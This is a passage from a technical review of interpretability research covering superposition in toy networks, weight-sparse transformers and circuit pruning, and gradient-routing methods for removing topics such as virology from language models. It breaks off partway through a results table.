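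This result holds only for a short time and assumes small starting weights, smooth activation functions and fixed surrounding layers. Dandi and colleagues tested the idea on real images with an algorithm that adds a few of these pairs at each boundary without gradient descent on the hidden layers. The task was to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. A convolutional network trained on 5,000 images with these additions came within 0.15 percentage points of one trained on 50,000 without them. Ordinary gradient descent was still better on the largest training sets, where the algorithm closed about half of the gap between layer-by-layer and joint training.

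Backward coupling helps a network find features, but it doesn't give each feature its own neuron. In the theory, a growing feature spreads over the neurons in proportions set by their starting weights, and several features can grow in the same neurons. Gradient routing masks gradients so that chosen data update only chosen parts of a network. The theory suggests that, as a side effect, this could prevent earlier layers from finding a feature at all if it blocks a signal from later layers.

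## Superposition and sparsity, 2022 to 2026

Unlike the two-neuron layer, a language model has far more features to store than neurons, and can lower its loss by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Most attempts to prevent superposition during training use sparsity, forcing most activations or weights to be zero. Sparsity has produced clearer neurons and much smaller circuits, but the networks with the clearest circuits need hundreds of times more computation than ordinary networks.

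### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each feature's direction. The constants b shift these measurements, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. The loss is the squared error of the recovered features, weighted by their importance.

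Suppose that three features, each either 0 or 1, share two dimensions. The most even arrangement places their directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The inner product of any two directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, h is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. The ReLU sets both negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are active, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5, and the ReLU leaves these positive readings unchanged.

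| Active features | Readings | After the ReLU | Correct values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

In the last row, the three directions cancel. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could then distinguish the full input from an empty one.

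Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features coincide. If each is active with probability p, independently of the others, the average error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. The best guess for the dropped feature is then its average value, p, which gives an average error of p(1 − p).

| Probability that a feature is active | Error when three features share | Error when the third is dropped |
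|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Sharing gives a lower error than dropping a feature whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.01 its error is about 65 times smaller, because sharing causes errors only when features occur together, while dropping a feature causes an error every time that feature occurs.

The benefit of superposition also depends on the ReLU. Without it, even one active feature would produce an error of 0.5, from the two false readings of −0.5. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Linear probes have a similar limitation. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that point in opposite directions along a single line. A ReLU decoder reads both correctly unless they are active at once, but the best linear probe explains only half of each feature's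 variance, however rare the features are. A low probe score can therefore mean that a feature is in superposition rather than absent.

### What the toy networks learned

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. When every feature was always active, the networks stored the five most important ones at right angles to each other and did not store the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more complicated shapes.

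One can calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the triangle above, D is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at particular fractions, such as 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. The changes between arrangements were abrupt. Elhage and colleagues took this as grounds for hope, since a sharp boundary implies conditions under which superposition disappears entirely instead of merely shrinking.

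Which features overlapped also depended on how often they occurred together in the data. Where possible, networks represented at right angles the features that usually occur together, and they tended to overlap features that never do. Networks could compute with features in superposition as well as store them. One with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features. But superposition also made networks more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to cause errors, because each overlap lets one feature interfere with another.

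Adding the usual sparsity penalty on activations, λ Σⱼ|hⱼ|, to the loss is enough to remove superposition from these toy networks. A feature of length 1 adds 1 to that sum if it lies along a neuron's axis and 1.41 if it lies halfway between two neurons' axes, so the penalty also discourages neurons that represent several features. With the penalty, the network drops its less important features, and its task loss rises.

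Elhage and colleagues expected the same remedy to require much more computation in language models, where many features are extremely rare. Language models can produce facts about several of these researchers, for example, whose names presumably account for less than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with a neuron for every such person would have to be much larger. The researchers suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a few blocks of neurons for each input, might provide the extra neurons without a matching rise in computation.

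### Early attempts to prevent it

Three months before the toy-model paper, largely the same group at the AI company Anthropic had tried to discourage shared neurons by changing the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in a transformer's feedforward layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest inputs. SoLU multiplies each input by its weight. A feature concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but a feature spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. SoLU therefore favours features that have their own neurons.

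In blinded tests, people quickly found a clear explanation for 60 per cent of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary ones. The gain was smaller in the largest models. SoLU alone reduced performance to that of a model 30 to 50 per cent smaller, but the team recovered the loss by adding an extra layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread.

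Unfortunately, the normalisation can also restore what SoLU suppresses. If SoLU makes all the activations in a layer ten times smaller, the normalisation makes them ten times larger again. The denominator of the softmax cancels completely:

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · eˣ)

Part of the suppression is therefore visible in the activations before normalisation but has no effect on the model's output. Elhage and colleagues found theoretical and experimental evidence that features which are spread across neurons survive as small activations, where they are harder to see. They still considered SoLU a net improvement because people understood more neurons than before, but the rise from 35 to 60 per cent does not mean that superposition fell by as much.

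*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), by Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, looked for monosemantic solutions that training could reach without any loss of performance. A monosemantic neuron responds to a single feature. Toy networks could settle into different minima with similar losses but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. The more monosemantic minima had moderately negative biases, and the team used this to produce networks with mostly monosemantic neurons. A negative bias plausibly helps because it keeps a neuron at zero unless its input is strong, so weak interference from other features doesn't activate it. Wider layers also made the networks more monosemantic but required more computation. These results are more encouraging than those for the activation penalty, because some of the mixing depended on which minimum training happened to reach. However, they come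 from toy networks with known features.

A later essay, *Training for Interpretability*, compares several penalties on a small language model trained on children's stories. A penalty on correlations between neurons lowered those correlations by about 40 per cent but made individual neurons respond to about 15 per cent more varied contexts. As with the rotated position and size, neurons can be uncorrelated and still mixed. Allowing only the most active 10 per cent of neurons to fire worked better, reducing the variety of contexts by roughly 30 per cent, though it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.8 to 20.5. About 35 per cent of the neurons never fired on the validation data. Sparse autoencoders trained on this model needed fewer active features but reconstructed the activations less accurately, so the features may have remained entangled in a less obvious form. The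 experiment covers one small model and two or three settings for each penalty, and is best read as a pilot.

### Training a transformer with almost no connections

SoLU restricts activations, but one can also restrict the weights. In the two-neuron layer, the tidy arrangement needs two nonzero incoming weights, one from s₁ to h₁ and one from s₂ to h₂, while the mixed arrangement needs four. A network limited to two such weights therefore has to use the tidy arrangement.

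Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied this idea to language models at OpenAI. They trained small transformers on Python code as follows:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, and reduce the share of entries kept until it reaches the target about halfway through training.

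The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough to displace another. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The team also kept only the largest quarter of activations at each point in the network, which helped a little, but stricter limits made the trade-off worse.

Since the number of nonzero weights is fixed separately from the width, the model can have more neurons without having more connections. Each neuron then reads from and writes to fewer places, reducing the need for one neuron to represent several features. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, wider models predicted text better and had smaller circuits. When the width was fixed, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse.

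### Pruning the model to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, to measure how well the models separated different behaviours. In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task.

The search works on nodes, which are individual neurons, attention channels, or places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream (the running list of activations that all layers share). Each node xᵢ gets an adjustable number τᵢ. If τᵢ is positive, the node works normally, and otherwise the search fixes its activation at its average over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to minimise

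L = L_task + k · (number of nodes kept)

Switching a node on or off is a step with no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Gao and colleagues then count the nonzero weights, or edges, that connect the remaining nodes.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Fixing every node outside a circuit at its average value left the task loss at the target, so the circuit was sufficient for the task. Ablating only the few nodes inside the circuit, while the rest of the network ran normally, severely damaged performance, so those nodes were also necessary.

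The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in the first layer becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 edges, so most of their connections serve some other purpose.

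Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. The team predicted from this description that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and the full model did make this error. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a small circuit, because nobody optimised the circuit to produce correct predictions of this kind.

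The three circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand are favourable examples, because they chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each. In the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could follow the algorithm but could not assign a clear meaning to every part. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes carried information in how strongly they fired, so explaining when they fired was not enough.

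### What sparsity costs, and the bridges to dense models

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation, in both training and use, than a dense model of comparable ability. Much of this is due to hardware, because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its dense-matrix units and about 60 trillion on its other units. Better software could close part of the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that no hardware could close it completely, because routing each weight individually takes up space on the chip. They have also not managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable.

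They conclude that nobody will train a frontier model this way. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but the team accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean. The team hopes to use sparse models to explain dense ones.

For this purpose, the team trained a sparse model alongside a frozen dense model, with a bridge before each attention and feedforward layer. A bridge consists of an encoder fᵢ, which translates the dense model's activations dᵢ into sparse ones, and a decoder gᵢ, which translates the sparse model's activations sᵢ back. One loss term makes the translations accurate:

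L_match = Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. Two further terms use hybrid runs, which start in one model, pass through a bridge and finish in the other. Training pushes each hybrid run's output towards the dense model's. Without these terms, a translation could be numerically close but still lose details that later layers depend on.

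Gao and colleagues then edited one channel of the sparse model, which records the type of quotation mark, and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while", had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models and hand-picked channels. They show that a sparse model can provide a usable direction for steering a dense one, but not whether the two models carry out the task by the same steps.

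### Whether the circuits are the model's own

The 16-fold figure depends on the pruning method as well as on the model. Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and repeated the comparison on three language tasks. On two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

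Drori then tested the pruning method on a task that the model should not have been able to do. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The normal version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning had in effect built a new mechanism out of the model's parts by choosing which nodes to remove.

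Circuits for real tasks showed similar problems. One node responded to female names in the pruned model and to male names in the original. In another test, the model had to supply the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned it using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used only the second rule, which fails whenever both names have the same gender. The full model answered 81 per cent of those same-gender cases correctly.

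Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks averaging might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the stricter test of replacing irrelevant activations with arbitrary ones from other inputs. A reply to Drori's post proposes letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove, so that a circuit can't rely on a convenient combination of removals. The size of the advantage is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with such a test. As Drori says, the criticism applies to the pruning, not to sparse training itself.

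### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the problem by studying individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They asked whether a person could describe in a few words when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules to describe those places. For one weight in the sparse code model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

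To test a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f applies, and measured how much of the damage this prevented:

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/(CE_∅ − CE₀)

CE₀ is the loss of the intact model, CE_∅ is the loss without the weight, and CE_f is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule applies. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. The opposite test restores the weight only where the rule does not apply, and should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if recovery was at least 0.75, recovery in the opposite test was at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes rules that are too broad to be informative.

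| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights sampled from the feedforward layers. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories, and the sparse model's rate is about six times higher than the other's. The drop between the columns also shows that a language model can easily write a plausible rule for a weight with no stable role. Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed.

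Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the sampled weights had no reliable short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard the share of weights they could describe as a lower bound, since the rules refer to nearby words and can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The rates also changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

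The study also found structure below the level of neurons. A neuron that appeared to detect numbers had nine nonzero incoming weights, several of which responded to numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. Whether such a neuron counts as disentangled depends on whether a user wants to edit "numbers" or "two-digit numbers".

However, sparse training may not be the only way to get compact circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that feedforward neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and use them to trace circuits. This doesn't refute the superposition account, because the neurons in a small circuit can still have other functions elsewhere, but it weakens the assumption that a dense model's own neurons are useless as a starting point.

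### Fractured representations

On the superposition account, networks mix features because they store more features than they have neurons. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley question this explanation in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They argue that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations" even when the network's outputs are right. A representation is fractured if the network computes what should be one thing in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if those pieces mix with unrelated ones.

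Their evidence comes from networks that each generate a single image. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so any neuron's output can also be displayed as an image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained others by gradient descent to generate the same pictures. These networks reproduced the pictures but had different internal representations. In the evolved network for a skull, neurons reflected the parts and symmetry of the picture, and changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. In the trained network, neurons showed irregular patterns, and changing weights distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with its parts.

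A network that draws one picture doesn't have to fit thousands of rare features into a few neurons, so a shortage of neurons doesn't obviously explain its entangled representations. If the hypothesis is right, wider layers alone would not disentangle representations, and the path that training takes would matter more. The hypothesis also gives another reason to doubt that correct outputs indicate well-structured representations.

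The evidence, though, covers only a handful of pictures and very small networks. The two kinds of network also differ in more than the use of gradient descent. The evolved ones produced many simpler pictures before the final one, and people selected them along the way, perhaps favouring those that changed in meaningful ways. Training an ordinary network on one finished picture provides no information about how a skull might vary, so nothing in the training favours giving the mouth its own weight. The claim that the same disorder harms creativity, generalisation and further learning in large models is a conjecture.

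### Overlap that might do useful work

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, disputes a different part of the diagnosis, arguing that some of the overlap between features encodes how they combine and is not just interference. For example, a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing that the lateness is fashionable, whereas "late" with "meeting" signals a problem. If so, removing the overlap would remove part of the computation.

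Claflin tested this on activations from a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. A sparse autoencoder represented the activations using 50,000 features. An additional component was trained to predict the autoencoder's error from weighted sums of the features and products of pairs of them. For two features with values f₁ and f₂, the product term has the form v₁v₂f₁f₂, which is nonzero only if both are active. Training the autoencoder and this component together reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162.

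Most of the improvement came from the weighted sums, which don't represent combinations in the intended sense. When Claflin put the reconstructed activations back into the language model, the weighted sums alone removed 50.9 per cent of the resulting distortion in its predictions. The product terms alone removed 8.6 per cent, and both together removed 51.9 per cent. Claflin accepts that a much larger autoencoder might learn many of the weighted sums as ordinary features.

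The more direct evidence comes from changing one of 7,500 "integration features", which Claflin extracted from the product terms with another autoencoder. The change affected formal and informal words differently depending on whether they were emotional (p = 0.027 for the interaction). This is modest support, since Claflin chose the feature because it responded most strongly to those same categories. The experiment also used small, predetermined word lists. The text that activated the integration features most consisted of punctuation marks and words such as "that", with no evident meaning.

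Product terms may also improve reconstruction for another reason. A network could compute "fashionably late" and store it as a separate feature with its own direction. Products of "late" and "party" would then help predict the activations even if the overlap between those two directions carried no information. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues suggest that overlap can be both informative and harmful, since their overlaps depended on which features occur together but still caused errors when overlapping features were active at the same time.

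Even in the joint training, Claflin trained only the autoencoder and the added component, and kept OpenLLaMA frozen. Testing whether language models need overlap to compute would require training them with and without pressure against it and comparing how well they handle combinations of features. The weight-sparse models come closest to such a test, and they predict text less well at a given amount of computation. But they also have fewer connections, so their lower performance doesn't show whether the missing overlap was contributing to the computation.

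## Controlling which parts of a network learn from which data, 2024 to 2026

Under a sparsity constraint, gradient descent still determines where in the network each ability ends up. This is a problem for a developer who wants to remove one ability, such as detailed knowledge of viruses, because the weights that support it may also serve many other purposes. Since 2024, researchers have tried to set the location in advance. Penalties on connections between groups of neurons made some circuits smaller but didn't make the groups specialize in different functions. Gradient routing has worked better because it uses labels to control which weights learn from which data. A developer can then delete the weights that learned a chosen topic.

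### Penalising connections between modules

A network would be easier to study if it consisted of modules, which are groups of neurons with few connections to other groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that large image classifiers are more modular than most copies of themselves with shuffled weights. But Golechha, Cope and Schoots found in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (2024) that these natural modules were too interconnected to study separately. When they split a layer of a small image classifier into the two best groups they could find, only about 60 per cent of the weight lay within the groups, compared with 50 per cent for a random split.

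They therefore added an "enmeshment loss" to training. Let Wᵢⱼ be the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. The measure behind the loss is

E = (sum of Wᵢⱼ over pairs in the same module) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ over all pairs)

Despite its name, E is high when the modules are separate. The training loss is L = L_task + λ·L_E, where L_E has to fall as E rises. The formula for E is flawed because positive and negative weights can cancel. Suppose two modules each have one internal connection of weight 1, and the connections between them have weights 2 and −2. E is then 2/2 = 1, the score for complete separation, although the strongest connections run between the modules. A later version squares every weight, which gives 2/10 = 0.2 in this example.

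The penalty raised E to 0.99 for four modules on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with little change in accuracy. Golechha and colleagues then pruned the network separately for each class and counted the parameters in the circuit that remained. An ordinary network's circuits had 61.25 per cent more parameters on average than those of the penalised network, with a range from 33 to 90 per cent. When the researchers switched off all modules but one, some modules still recognised certain classes almost perfectly on their own, which looked like specialisation.

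Golechha and colleagues withdrew the paper in July 2025 because some of its interpretations were wrong and the technique had not scaled well. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) added the missing comparison by also switching groups of neurons on and off in ordinary networks. Those groups also specialised in certain classes, so the penalty had not caused the specialisation. Neither the modular nor the ordinary version of the language model Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, had modules that specialised in a type of question.

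The circuits were still smaller after the correction, but only for small image classifiers. Golechha and colleagues argue that the circuits must have been reorganised, since the penalised connections made up 0.37 per cent of the network's parameters. But the circuits themselves contained less than 1 per cent of the parameters, so the loss of those connections could explain a good part of the difference.

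Separate modules can still share jobs because the penalty depends only on the weights. It is just as low when two modules each do half of both jobs as when each does one job. As with statistical independence, the objective needs more information about what to separate.

### Masking the backward pass

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer decide which parts of a network may learn from each kind of training example. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole network still contributes to every prediction.

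Ordinary training finds the gradient at each point v of the network by adding up contributions from every later point u that depends directly on v. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a number α, which the developer chooses for each example:

∂L/∂v = Σᵤ α(v,u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

The usual rule has α = 1 everywhere, and α = 0 blocks the gradient. In code, one can do this by replacing an activation h with

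h′ = m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h)

where m is the mask. The stop-gradient operation returns its input unchanged on the forward pass but passes no gradient back. The value of h′ therefore equals h for any m, while the gradient that reaches h is m times its usual size.

For example, suppose that a network should output 1 for sentences about viruses, and computes its output as h₁ + h₂. On these sentences h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and the weights start at a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. The developer wants only h₁ to learn the topic, so the mask is 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂. With a learning rate of 0.5 and half the squared error as the loss, one update goes as follows:

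1. The output is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which is 0.3 too low.
2. The gradient for each neuron would be 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The mask leaves this unchanged for h₁ and turns it into 0 for h₂.
3. The weight a rises by 0.5 × 0.3 to 0.65, and b stays at 0.2. Without the mask, b would have risen to 0.35.
4. On the next pass the output is 0.85.

More updates bring a to 0.8, which makes the output correct. If the developer then deletes h₁, the output falls to 0.2, which is what h₂ contributed before training on the topic. After ordinary training, the same deletion would leave an output of 0.35.

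Cloud and colleagues remove an ability from a language model with a method they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They add new neurons to some layers, train the whole model from scratch while routing chosen data to the new neurons, and then delete those neurons. A few steps of fine-tuning on other data repair the damage from the deletion.

### What gradient routing isolated

The first test used an autoencoder that compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty on the size of the activations. They then trained a new decoder on each half alone. The decoder trained on the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation is hard to achieve, because a code trained only on one set of digits can normally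 be used to reconstruct the other set quite well.

In a language model with 303 million parameters, the team routed a single word, "California", to one number in the residual stream. The words whose output directions aligned best with that number included "California" as well as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the team had not routed. Adding a constant to this number steered the model towards writing about California.

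The same spread beyond the labelled data makes gradient routing useful for removing capabilities. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. They compared gradient routing with data filtering, which leaves the forest stories out of training and is usually the standard for other methods to match. When the team hid some of the labels, so that the unlabelled forest stories counted as ordinary ones, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did. Gradient routing kept this advantage after retraining on 64 forest stories.

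Routing had little advantage when every forest story had a label. In that case, filtering resisted retraining best. After the team accounted for the general damage that routing caused, routing did no better than RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a post-hoc method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the forget data. The damage from routing grew with the amount of data routed.

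Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage over filtering when labels are missing to an effect they call absorption. In the example above, suppose that labelled sentences have already raised a to 0.8. An unlabelled sentence about viruses can update both neurons, but the output is already 1, so the error is zero and b doesn't change. Under filtering, the network would never have trained on the labelled sentences, so its output would still be 0.7 and the unlabelled sentence would raise b.

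Absorption requires the designated neurons to be active on unlabelled data too. The team also tested DEMix, an older design that gives each labelled kind of data its own block of neurons. Under DEMix, only h₂ in the example would process the unlabelled sentence, so the output would be 0.2 and one update would raise b to 0.6. Deleting DEMix's forest block removed the ability when all labels were present, but not when any were missing.

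In their largest model, which had 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair on web text and retraining on two virology documents, the remaining increases were 0.18 on virology texts and 0.03 on web text. The virology increase was almost the same when the team left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words. The repair used mainly web text, which may explain part of the gap between the two remaining increases.

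### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask applies. Blocking the gradient at an activation also keeps it from reaching earlier layers through that activation, and it leaves the neuron's outgoing weight free to learn. In the example, suppose the output is u₁h₁ + u₂h₂, with both u's starting at 1. The gradient for u₂ is the error times h₂, or −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06, and the mask on h₂ does not block it.

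Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), therefore computes all gradients in the usual way and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It divides the training data into three groups:

| Training data | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | Whole network | Designated weights only |
| Labelled as retain data | Designated weights at zero | All other weights |
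| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

The second row prepares the network to work without the designated weights, which the developer sets to zero after training.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward neurons for biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article one label, and biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the text. The labels are imperfect, as they would be in practice, because articles on medicine or chemistry often contain biology.

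The team compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. SGTM ended with a higher loss on biology than either filter, and it kept this advantage when the team compared checkpoints with the same loss on general topics. On medicine and the other neighbouring fields, its final loss was between those of the two filters. The SGTM model had therefore learned something from articles that the strict filter discarded, but less biology from them than the weakly filtered model had.

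The method slightly raised the loss on general topics, by the equivalent of about 5 per cent of the training computation. Both models trained on filtered data did better on general topics than a model trained on everything, because their training used the same computation on fewer subjects.

To test whether the knowledge was gone or only suppressed, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched the unfiltered model's.

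| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as long as RMU to relearn biology, and the same time as the strictly filtered model. Part of this resistance may come from SGTM's slightly weaker general ability. An earlier checkpoint of the weakly filtered model, with the same general loss as SGTM, relearned biology at the same rate as SGTM in the later stages.

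### Why unlabelled examples reach the designated weights

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels in a controlled experiment. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, hid a share of the Spanish labels, and used SGTM to remove the Spanish. They then measured how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on Spanish. With 20 per cent of the labels missing, the largest model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model learns from 965,000. They call this ratio leakage, and it is about 0.7 per cent here, compared with 100 per cent, by definition, for filtering.

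In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the labels missing. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish and English have largely different vocabularies, and the team chose the missing labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss the same kind of example repeatedly.

The team looked for absorption in the gradients. They removed all masks from a model trained with complete labels and measured the size of each example's gradient relative to the size of the weights. Spanish examples produced much larger gradients in the designated weights than in the others, and English examples did the reverse. This fits the idea that the first labelled examples build Spanish features in the designated weights and later Spanish examples mostly adjust those features.

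But the remaining weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the directions of the gradients also matter.

### Several removable modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to several topics at once. They wanted to let a virologist use a model with knowledge of virology, while other users get the same model without that knowledge. Filtering would require a separate training run for each combination of topics.

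Their design, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small blocks of neurons beside the large "core" block in each layer, with one small block per topic. The layer's output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where Eᵢ is block i and mᵢ is 1 if the block is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. On virology text, the virology module is also on and always learns, while the rest of the network learns only some of the time. This probability sets a trade-off, because core updates improve the model's virology but leave more of it behind after deletion. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works equally well with and without it.

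Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios. A ratio of 0.6 on a topic means the model predicts text on that topic as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training. In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, they gave four of 48 story topics their own modules and kept at most one module on at a time.

| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
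|---|---|---|---|---|
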